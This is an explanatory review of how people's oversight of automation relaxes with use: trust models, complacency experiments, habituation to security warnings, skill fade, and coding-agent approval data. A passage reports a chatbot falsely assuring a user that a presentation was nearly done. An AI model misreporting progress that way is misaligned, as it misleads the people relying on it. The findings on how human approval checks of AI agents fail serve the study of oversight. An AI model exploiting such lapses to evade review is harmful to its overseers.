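# How Quickly People Relax Their Oversight of Automation as They Get Used to It

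## What changes with use, and how the change is measured

A driver whose new car can hold its lane and speed keeps both hands on the wheel in the first week, but in the fourth week often takes both hands off.

People who use an automated system for weeks or years tend to watch it less and approve more of what it does, and some stop supervising it. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reports that attention slipped among ten Volvo drivers whom researchers filmed for a month. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road, and that duty did not change during the month. The problem is older than AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground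 after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. It also describes the opposite problem, in which paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of them. How quickly people relax affects how long they will keep supervising AI systems closely.

### Acceptance, reliance and oversight norms

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include autopilots and coding agents (AI systems that write software and take actions on a computer). Human oversight of automation means monitoring it, approving or correcting what it does, and stopping it when necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight is deliberate, and that somebody must hold the job and have enough understanding and control to intervene.

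Acceptance is the comfort, trust and support that people report in surveys about a system. Reliance is behavior, such as using the system, leaving it unwatched or following its output without checking. An oversight norm is the expected level of oversight, as set by a rule, an employer, a product default or custom. Drift is a change in any of these as people gain experience with a system, toward either more or less caution. Tenure is a person's experience with a system, counted in sessions, miles or weeks.

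Acceptance and reliance can diverge because people's actions depend on more than their attitudes. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust the automation and still lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An office worker whose employer builds a chatbot into every task could use it more each month but like it less, so that reliance rises while acceptance falls.

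Reliance changed in the Volvo trial, but the norm did not. A norm can also change without anyone gaining experience. On August 14, 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed the default setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, for new sessions on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated check now vets each action that the user previously had to approve. People who signed up for those plans just after the change therefore started with less human approval than people who had signed up the week before, whatever either group thought of the product.

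Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps the outputs provides no meaningful oversight. By that reasoning, reliance on a system can make a legal norm ineffective without any change to its text.

### Where the evidence comes from

A panel follows the same people over time, so it can measure both gross and net change. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, define gross change as the count of everyone who moved and net change as what remains after opposite moves cancel. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports both kinds of movement in a panel of students. After a lecture on AI coding assistants, 49.3% trusted them more and 16.9% trusted them less. The students then did a project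 with the tools. Among those whose trust had risen after the lecture, 48.6% gained still more and 40.0% lost some. A class average would have combined these gains and losses into one mild trend.

Panels are often small and short, members drop out, and answering the same question repeatedly can change the answer. A panel may also start too late to catch the change. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) compared weeks one and two with weeks three and four, and one of their three groups was already highly distracted in the first two weeks. The problem is worse in experiments on AI advice, because most of them last a single session, as de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*.

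Opinion polls are usually repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a new sample each time. New samples reflect changes in the population, and one weak round does less damage than it would in a panel, which follows the same people throughout. But repeated cross-sections show only net change. If 40% of adults trust driverless cars in two successive years, it may be that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of the public gained trust while another tenth lost it.

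Companies' usage records provide a different kind of evidence, which analysts can sort by how long people have used a product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, has data on what Claude Code users do in their first sessions and in their 750th. Such records cover huge numbers of people and, unlike surveys, capture behaviour. But they record clicks without showing how much attention users paid, so a careful approval looks the same as a reflexive one. And unless analysts track the same accounts over time, they are comparing different people when they compare new and experienced users. *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter* (2026) gives the remedy in another setting, which is to fix a group's members at the start and follow them to learn what later became of the group.

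The last kind of evidence is the record of changes to rules and staffing, such as when a regulator dropped a requirement, a firm changed a default, or an operator removed the human supervisor from the vehicle. These records give exact dates for decisions that bind people, but there are few of them, and they rarely include a comparison group or a full account of the motives. Formal changes can also lag behind practice. By June 2026, two months before Anthropic changed its default, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written standing rules that let at least some commands run without a request for approval.

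### Other explanations for an apparent drift

If data show that experienced users check less than new ones, experience may have relaxed them, but four other explanations could also account for the difference.

One possible explanation is that the system improved. Cars and coding agents receive new software in the middle of a study, and people may be responding to a better product. Ian Reagan, who led the driving research, could not say whether software changes explained the differences between the groups of drivers, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024). The longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's coding agent nearly doubled in length over three months. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would be expected to produce a jump at each release. This is reasonable evidence that improved capability was not the whole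 cause, but it is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic says the product around the model improved daily, which would also produce a smooth rise.

Cautious users may have left. Imagine that half the users check everything, half check nothing, and nobody ever changes. If the careful half tires of the product sooner, the share of checkers falls with tenure although no individual has relaxed. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found this effect on the discussion site Reddit. The longer users had been on the site, the more the average active user posted, which suggests that people post more as they settle in. They did not. The less active users had quit earlier and dropped out of the average. Anthropic concedes the same weakness in its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which compares chatbot accounts at least six months old with newer ones: early adopters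 chose themselves, and people who gave up are missing. (The older accounts in that comparison handed over less to the chatbot, the opposite of what coding-agent users do with approvals.)

Newcomers can also change the mix of users, which hides real drift, whereas departures would create the appearance of drift where there was none. In the hypothetical example below, each person lets 10% of a system's actions through unchecked in their first month, and that share rises by 10 percentage points each month. Nobody leaves, and the number of users doubles every month.

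| Month | Early users (100 people) | February joiners (100) | March joiners (200) | April joiners (400) | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | – | – | – | 20% |
| February | 30% | 10% | – | – | 20% |
| March | 40% | 20% | 10% | – | 20% |
| April | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The average stays flat although every column rises. If recruitment stopped in May, the average would jump to 30% in a month, even if each person kept relaxing their oversight at the same pace. Readers can therefore learn little about users from a flat average in a fast-growing product, and a sudden rise may only mean that growth has slowed.

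An average over all users can hide how individuals change when newcomers keep joining. Barbosa and colleagues found that Reddit users who joined in 2008 wrote comments about 16% longer in 2014 than in their first year. Those who joined in later years also wrote longer comments over time, after an initial drop. Yet the average over all users fell by about 14% in the same period, because each year's newcomers were more numerous and started out writing shorter comments. In Claude Code, the median run stayed near 45 seconds while the longest runs got longer, and Anthropic attributes the stable median partly to inexperienced newcomers.

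The last explanation is news, such as a fatal crash or a widely praised new model, which can change how much both beginners and veterans check in the same week. Today's date equals the date of joining plus tenure, so no dataset can fully separate steady effects of all three. If everyone joined on the same day, as in a typical panel, tenure and date are the same variable. Staggered joining dates help. If people in their first month in June check less than people in their first month in January did, experience cannot explain the gap, because both groups have equally little of it. News could explain it, but so could a better product or a different sort of recruit.

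### Measures of speed

The simplest measure is percentage points per month. The share of Claude Code users with standing permission rules was growing by roughly 5 points every 5 weeks in mid-2026, or about 4.3 points a month. This figure is easy to read but unreliable to extrapolate, because at that pace the share would pass 100% within a year.

Driving studies mostly use odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and an odds ratio divides the later odds by the earlier ones. If a share goes from 20% to 40%, it doubles, but the odds ratio is (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.20/0.80) = 2.7. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of shares grows with the size of the change. IIHS described its drivers as 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month. That figure may be an odds ratio, since Reagan and colleagues, who reused the study's method, estimate odds. A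 17-fold rise in odds would take a driver from 1% of the time to about 15%, or from 20% to 81%, so the amount of hands-free driving cannot be worked out from the ratio without the starting level.

For forecasts, the most useful measure is the change in log-odds per doubling of experience. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the share being measured, and they can rise steadily without the share passing 100%. Experience is counted in doublings because going from 50 to 100 sessions may matter about as much as going from 400 to 800. For example, use of auto-approve, the setting that lets an agent act without asking a person first, rises from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% at 750. Taking 50 as the starting point, the log-odds rise by ln 2.7, or 0.98, over 3.9 doublings, which gives 0.98 ÷ 3.9 = 0.25 per doubling. If the typical new user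 had completed only 10 sessions, the same rise would span 6.2 doublings, or 0.16 per doubling. The choice of starting point therefore changes the estimate by more than a third, and both estimates still compare different people, so the problems described above apply.

### When relaxing is warranted

None of these measures shows whether people were wrong to relax their oversight. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". Someone who starts out distrusting a system and checks it less as they learn about it is moving toward calibrated trust. Complacency means checking less than the system's true failure rate and the stakes warrant.

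A rough calculation can distinguish a justified reduction in checking from complacency. Checking an action is worthwhile when the failure rate, times the chance that the check catches a failure, times the loss from a missed failure, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and catches half of all failures, and a missed failure takes three hours to repair. Then checking is worthwhile as long as failures are more common than 10 ÷ (0.5 × 10,800), or about 1 in 540. If an update cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000, the user is right to stop checking. If the user stops out of boredom while the rate is still 1 in 100, that is complacency. A log of approvals would look identical in both cases.

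Users can be justified in relaxing their oversight even when the system has not changed, because they have learned something about it. But a run of n actions without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. To be that sure the rate is below a threshold of 1 in 540, a user needs about 1,600 clean actions in a row, which a busy programmer might see in a few weeks. If a failure would instead lose 1,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to 1 in 180,000 and the user needs 540,000 clean actions. Where failures are rare and very damaging, one person's good experience is almost no reason to stop checking, however persuasive it feels.

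The calculation also depends on how good the human check was to begin with. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and slipped one plainly dangerous command into the permission prompts, the requests for approval that its coding agent makes before acting. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures in support of its new default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so professionals guarding their own systems may do better. Taken at face value, the figures make it reasonable to hand approval to the automated check, but not to switch approvals off and put nothing in their place, as users could already do. Drift was part of the testers' weakness, since they blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but they missed most of the commands even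 when fresh.

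## How experience raises trust, and why one failure lowers it sharply

Most theories of trust in automation hold that people learn how much to trust a machine by watching it succeed and fail. Muir, an early researcher, expected trust to grow in stages. People would first learn whether the machine behaves consistently (predictability), then whether they can count on it (dependability), and only later have faith that it could cope with situations they had not yet seen. Muir and Moray tested this order in 1996 with people who ran a simulated pasteurization plant, and *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their results suggested the reverse. If faith comes first, a new user's trust rests on reputation or hope, which experience then confirms or corrects. The operators also lost trust at any sign of incompetence in the machine, even one that had no effect on overall performance.

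Lee and Moray (1992) wrote trust as a time series. In their model, which Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, summarize, trust now depends on trust a moment ago, on how well the task is going and on whether the automation has failed. A simplified version is

T(now) = a × T(before) + b × performance − c × failure,

where "failure" is 1 if the automation has just failed and 0 otherwise. If a is 0.6, a failure that takes 10 points off trust still accounts for 6 points at the next step and 3.6 at the one after, so trust recovers gradually. Failures also have much more influence than successes, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which draws on Lee and Moray's experiments and several later ones.

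### The Beta model

Under a linear rule like this one, a failure costs as much trust on the thousandth use as on the first. Guo and Yang avoid that by keeping two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Their model treats trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1, and predicts its average:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before the first use, and the larger they are, the more experience it takes to shift that belief.

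As an illustration, suppose a new user starts with α = β = 2, w_s = 1 and w_f = 5, so trust is 0.50. Twenty successes raise α to 22 and trust to 22/24, or 0.92. One failure then raises β to 7 and cuts trust to 22/29, or 0.76. To get back to 0.92, the user needs α = 77, which takes 55 more successes. The table repeats the calculation for longer runs without a failure, and its last column gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after each run.

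| Failure-free uses | Trust | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to recover | 95% upper bound on failure rate before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 5 | – |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 55 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 505 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9965 | 5,005 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 75,005 | 0.01% |

A failure on the first use lowers trust sharply, but five successes restore it. After 2,000 uses without a failure, the same failure would take thousands of successes to erase, but it lowers trust so little that the user would probably carry on as before. In this model, long experience makes people less responsive to failures.

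Part of the sharp drop in trust comes from arithmetic and would occur even if people were not especially sensitive to failure. If both outcomes have the same weight, w_s = w_f = 1, then for the user with 20 successes, one more success raises trust by 0.003, while a failure lowers it by 0.037, eleven times as much. The failure is more informative because the user has already seen many successes and no failures. A fall in trust after a single error therefore doesn't prove that the user overreacted.

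Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones while looking for threats, with help from an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and reported their trust after every trial. For most participants, the fitted w_f was larger than w_s. The model's typical error in predicting a person's trust was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. These predictions relied on each person's first ten trust reports and a new report every ten trials after that. When new reports came only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

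Some people did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely throughout, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and it used a detector whose reliability never changed and whose mistakes participants learned of immediately. It supports the shape of the curve over a hundred trials, but applying it to months of use is extrapolation.

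The model also gives the level at which trust eventually settles. If the system succeeds with probability r, that level is

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f).

With r = 0.9 and failures weighted five times as heavily as successes, trust settles at 0.64, well below the true reliability. If so, experience should make people too cautious, yet the drivers and coding-agent users relax their oversight. One possible explanation is that users do not see every failure. If they notice only one failure in five and count the others as successes, the system seems to work 98% of the time and trust settles at 0.91. Checking less also raises trust, because an unchecked failure often looks like a success, at least for a while.

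### Comfort and evidence

Trust in the worked example passes 0.9 after 20 uses, but 20 uses are weak evidence of reliability. The 3/n rule from the previous section approximates the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the exact solution for n = 20 is about 14%. A user who feels comfortable after 20 uses therefore hasn't ruled out a system that fails one time in eight. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free uses, or more than eight years at ten uses a day.

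Surveys are poorly suited to showing this gap. On a seven-point scale, the trust values in the table become 6.5 after 20 uses, 6.9 after 200 and 7.0 after 2,000. Ratings can then rise no further, although it would take much more evidence to show that failures are rarer still. Someone who answers "7" may have good grounds for accepting a 1-in-500 risk but almost none for accepting a 1-in-50,000 risk.

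The bound also assumes that all uses are alike. Twenty trips on a dry highway are little evidence of how the automation will perform in snow, and a software update can make the earlier record obsolete.

### When a reasonable person stops checking

The earlier test of whether a check is worthwhile used the system's true failure rate, but users must act on the rate they believe. If q is the believed probability of failure, L is the loss a check would prevent if the system failed, and c is the burden of checking, a reasonable person stops checking once q falls below c/L.

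In the Beta model, we can take q to be one minus trust, or β/(α + β). Suppose a clerk checks invoices that an AI system has drafted. A check takes one minute and a missed error loses 50 minutes, so the clerk stops checking when q falls below 1/50, or 2%. Starting from α = β = 2 as before, q after n clean invoices is 2/(4 + n), which first drops below 2% at the 97th. The clerk then stops on the basis of a best guess, though a failure rate of 3% is still consistent with the data.

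If the next invoice contains an error and the clerk hears of it, q jumps to 6.6%. Checking is then worthwhile again until 245 more invoices have gone through without trouble. But a clerk who no longer checks will hear of the error only if somebody complains. The rule counts the benefit of catching errors but not the benefit of learning how often they happen. A clerk who went on checking one invoice in twenty would spend an average of three seconds per invoice and still get some information about how often errors happen.

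This calculation is an illustration, and its most serious omission is failures that are rare and severe. Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 contains an error that costs 1,000 hours to put right and that a check would always catch it. The expected loss is then six minutes per invoice, six times the cost of checking, so the clerk should never stop. Yet about 99% of clerks would reach the 97th invoice without having met such an error, and the rule would tell them all to stop. The rule also ignores harm to people other than the clerk, and it assumes that the clerk's attention is as good on the 97th check as on the first. (The next section takes up experiments on complacency, where attention is the main concern.)

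### Trust in repeated drives

Recovery can be much faster than in the worked example. Thirty-one people in a driving simulator rode in a car that overtook other vehicles by itself, and they rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtakings. In one group nothing went wrong, and average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. In the other group the car malfunctioned halfway through and stopped at the side of the road. Trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but it was back at 5.74 after the next overtaking, and by the seventh the two groups did not differ significantly. The malfunction was harmless, so the result may not carry over to a failure that injures or badly frightens someone.

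Take-over requests, in which the car signals the driver to resume control, also lowered trust, even though the car was working as designed. Trust soon recovered after the first request, but it kept falling after another at the end of the drive, from 5.72 to 5.02 in the group that had seen no malfunction.

A follow-up with 47 people suggests that expectations affect trust as much as the malfunction itself. Some participants learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and went through one in practice. Their trust barely fell when a malfunction happened on the main drive (5.75 to 5.67), while trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without that preparation. Designers could use such preparation to keep trust calibrated, though it could also keep people comfortable with a system that fails often.

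Trust also fell after failures and take-over requests in other experiments. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants, whose trust dropped after both kinds of event. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had drivers take four short simulated trips. On every trip the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and on two of them it gave no warning. Among the 50 drivers with usable data, trust was lower at the end than before the first trip, and whether the car gave a warning mattered most to trust during the session. Because every trip contained a failure, these drivers never had a long period without failures, which might have restored their trust.

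A first drive in a partially automated car can raise trust in some respects and lower it in others. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, surveyed 106 employees of a Dutch ministry before, just after and two weeks after they drove such cars for about 20 minutes. The employees rated whether the car could handle each of 12 situations without their help. Right after the drive, trust had risen for two situations, ordinary highway driving and a car braking hard in front, both of which the cars could handle. It had fallen for five, a mix of changes that an overall trust score would have obscured. For highway curves, where the cars sometimes strayed out of lane, it fell from 3.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale. It also fell for a deer crossing the road, which none of the cars could detect and none of the drivers had encountered. An expert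 in the passenger seat had explained the car's functions, so the explanation may have caused some of the changes that Walker and colleagues attribute to experience.

Trust may also drift back toward its starting level when people spend time away from a system. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues had 25 people supervise a simulated car with partial automation in two sessions of about 45 minutes, a week apart. Trust rose during the first session for 17 people, 12 of whom came back less trusting than they had left. It fell for seven, six of whom came back more trusting. The change in trust during the session correlated at −0.57 with the change over the following week, which Hunter and colleagues interpret as people forgetting part of what they had learned.

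That interpretation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The rating from the end of the first session is the end point of the first change and the starting point of the second. If someone happened to answer a little too high that day, their ratings would show a rise followed by a decline, even if their trust never changed. Hunter and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hartwich and others (2019) that found no significant loss of trust over eight weeks, although the car in that experiment had never failed. An occasional user may well relax more slowly than a daily one, but these data are too limited to estimate by how much.

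With regular use, trust seems to level off within a handful of sessions. Hunter and colleagues summarize a study by Beggiato and others (2015) that followed drivers through ten trips with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The drivers' trust stopped rising after about the fifth trip.

The events in those sessions may matter more than the number of sessions. Nkusi and colleagues (2025) concluded from a literature review that the sequence and quality of key events shape drivers' adaptation more than the length of exposure does. The Technical University of Munich reports the same conclusion in a short post, *trust in automated driving systems*.

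Two simulator experiments fit that view. In each, people made five city drives over nine to thirteen days in a car with partial automation. The 22 people in the first experiment encountered no system limits. The 23 in the second had five take-over requests on every drive, and they trusted the car less. On the last drive, the car failed to react to a speed sign and a construction barrier. In the first group, 86% of drivers intervened only after passing the sign, and two hit the obstacle. In the second, 65% intervened that late, and one crashed. The difference in reaction time was statistically significant, though the experiments ran months apart and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Both groups had spent the same time with the car, so that cannot explain the difference. A very reliable system may therefore leave its users less prepared than one that regularly requires them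 to take over.

### Advice from AI systems

Trust in AI advice may change in jumps. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial, a participant saw the AI system's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and then estimated the chance that the system would be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of trials.

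Biswas and colleagues compared the estimates with a benchmark much like the Beta model with equal weights:

belief = (S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

p₀ is the person's starting belief, and S is the weight of that belief, measured in past observations. With p₀ = 0.7 and S = 10, one success raises belief to 0.73 and one failure lowers it to 0.64. On average, people adjusted their beliefs about half as much as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that changed at all, the slope was 0.949, close to the full adjustment.

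The second figure leaves out every trial in which people failed to respond, so it doesn't show that they are nearly perfect learners with occasional lapses. Biswas and colleagues make this point and add that an unchanged number may only mean that someone rounds their answers. Still, the gap between the outcome and a person's prior belief predicted whether their report would change. If larger surprises cause these changes, people who expect a system to be right 95% of the time will barely register another success but will notice a failure. Their trust could then stay level for weeks and fall within a minute when the system fails.

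### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two findings that seem to conflict can both be true of the same person, before and after they see an algorithm make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person, an effect they called "algorithm appreciation". Participants in those experiments got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecasts better than a human.

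In the Beta model, repeated feedback should move an admirer and a skeptic of the same algorithm toward the same level of trust. For an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, the admirer might start at 0.90 (α = 18, β = 2) and the skeptic at 0.10 (α = 2, β = 18). If successes and failures count equally, 100 observed outcomes bring the admirer down to 0.82 and the skeptic up to 0.68. After 1,000, they are at 0.80 and 0.79. But if failures count five times as much as successes, both settle at 0.44, and more feedback will not raise their trust to the algorithm's actual accuracy.

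For two people's trust to converge, both need to see the outcomes. Biswas and colleagues showed participants whether the AI system was right even when the participants had not used it. Outside the laboratory, a skeptic who avoids a tool doesn't see its successes, and an admirer who never checks it misses many of its failures, so both can keep a mistaken first impression for a long time.

### Use without trust

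More recently, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that people keep using chatbots because they feel more capable with them, rather than because they trust them, and that this feeling often outweighs concerns about accuracy. They studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It assured her several times that it was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She had to make the presentation herself, yet she kept using the chatbot. A medical student said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place" after receiving a made-up figure in investment advice.

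These cases show that low trust and heavy use can go together, but not that perceived agency is the cause. Beacock and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the research firm Gemic, recruited only people who were already using chatbots every day. This excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error, so the users in the sample were bound to look tolerant of errors.

An ordinary weighing of gains and losses could also explain this behavior. Suppose a chatbot saves 30 minutes on each task, but one time in ten it makes an error that loses the user two hours. It still saves an average of 18 minutes per task, so a user who fully expects errors should keep using it. Perceived agency may describe how that gain feels to people, but the study does not separate the feeling from the gain.

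The argument is stronger for use than for checking. A person can keep using an unreliable tool and check everything it produces, as the stop-checking rule implies they should when q is high. If benefits drive use and trust drives checking, people should use a tool about as much after a serious error but check it more often. The medical student is a counterexample, because he said the error had not made him more cautious. To find out how common his response is, researchers would have to recruit people when they first start using a chatbot, keep those who quit in the data, and record how often the others check answers before and after an error.

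## How attention and skill fade under reliable automation

People can check a system less, or less well, even if their opinion of it hasn't improved. Their attention can shift to other tasks within minutes. Repeated warnings lose their effect over days, and unused skills fade over months.

### Attention moves to other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

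Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on a version with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automated routine caught 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low setting, which left two or seven for the person. The person had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had drifted and press a key. One group's routine varied and the other's did not. Their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the 11 blocks that followed. Detection rose above 80% after the fourth block in the group whose routine varied, and it stayed low in the other group. Both groups had detected most malfunctions when they monitored by hand.

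Within the constant group, people did about equally badly at both settings. A routine that misses seven of 16 malfunctions is unreliable, so too much trust is unlikely to explain their lapses. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people stop revising their view of a system that never changes. Competition for attention is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also to catch whatever the routine missed. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

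Inattention can cancel out the benefit of better automation. If a routine catches 87.5% of malfunctions and its supervisor catches 30% of the rest, together they catch 91%. A routine that catches only 56% does equally well if its supervisor catches 80% of the rest.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Freeing people from other tasks may not help for long either. In simulated cars with partial automation, people assigned to watch for hazards noticed fewer of them as a 40-minute drive went on, and they found the watching stressful.

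For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and asked them about every two minutes what kind of thing they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered by hand with computer guidance, and 7% when they flew without guidance.

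### Why people miss rare failures

Signal detection theory, the standard model of how people pick out faint signals, gives a reason to expect that rarer failures are harder to catch. The gauge experiments do not show this effect, because detection was about equally poor at both constant settings.

Suppose a supervisor gives each action of an automated system a score for how wrong it looks. Sound actions score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The supervisor steps in when the score passes a threshold. If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally costly, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

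1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p),

where p is the share of actions that are faulty.

| Share of actions that are faulty | Best threshold | Faults caught | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

This supervisor gives every action full attention and still misses almost all of the rarest faults, because an odd-looking action is far more likely to be sound than faulty. Real supervisors also look away, so they miss even more.

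If a missed fault does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold becomes 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/(k × p)). With one faulty action in 1,000 and k = 999, the threshold returns to 1.0. The supervisor should then catch 84% of faults and accept wrongly stopping 16% of sound actions. A supervisor who sets the threshold by how often faults occur, and ignores how much damage they do, is complacent even if they watch constantly.

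### Repeated warnings lose their effect

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, starts almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that.

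Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied how attention to warnings changes over days and weeks. In the laboratory, they scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in color, symbol or movement. A participant's gaze paused on an image 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth.

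By the study's estimates, each repetition within a day reduced the number of pauses by about 0.25, or about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. A night's break restored 0.37, roughly half of that loss, and the rest carried over to the next day. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better throughout the week, but attention to them recovered no more overnight than attention to warnings that stayed the same.

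Vance and colleagues also ran a field study to test whether people obey warnings less as they get used to them. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The students saw about five permission warnings a day. The researchers had instructed them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. At the start, they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, compared with 76% among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

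The log-odds of rejecting a dangerous app fell by about 0.027 with each warning that always looked the same and by 0.012 with each warning whose appearance changed. Varying the appearance more than halved the speed of the decline but did not stop it. The odds of rejection were also about 2.2 times as high when the warning came after a break of a day or more, though this estimate is imprecise.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms, which would be a change of opinion rather than habituation. Vance and colleagues answer that this was equally true of both groups, yet the students with changing warnings remained more careful. That is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap between the groups to habituation, but the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing could come from either cause.

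Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. In an online experiment, *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two messages looked alike. A coding agent's permission prompts, which look much the same whether the command is harmless or destructive, seem likely to cause the same problem.

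### Unused skills fade

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Those are often the hardest cases, and operators who no longer do the routine work have had little practice for them. They get even less practice as the automation becomes more reliable.

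Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them. The trainees' instrument scanning and handling of the controls had held up well, but their thinking skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

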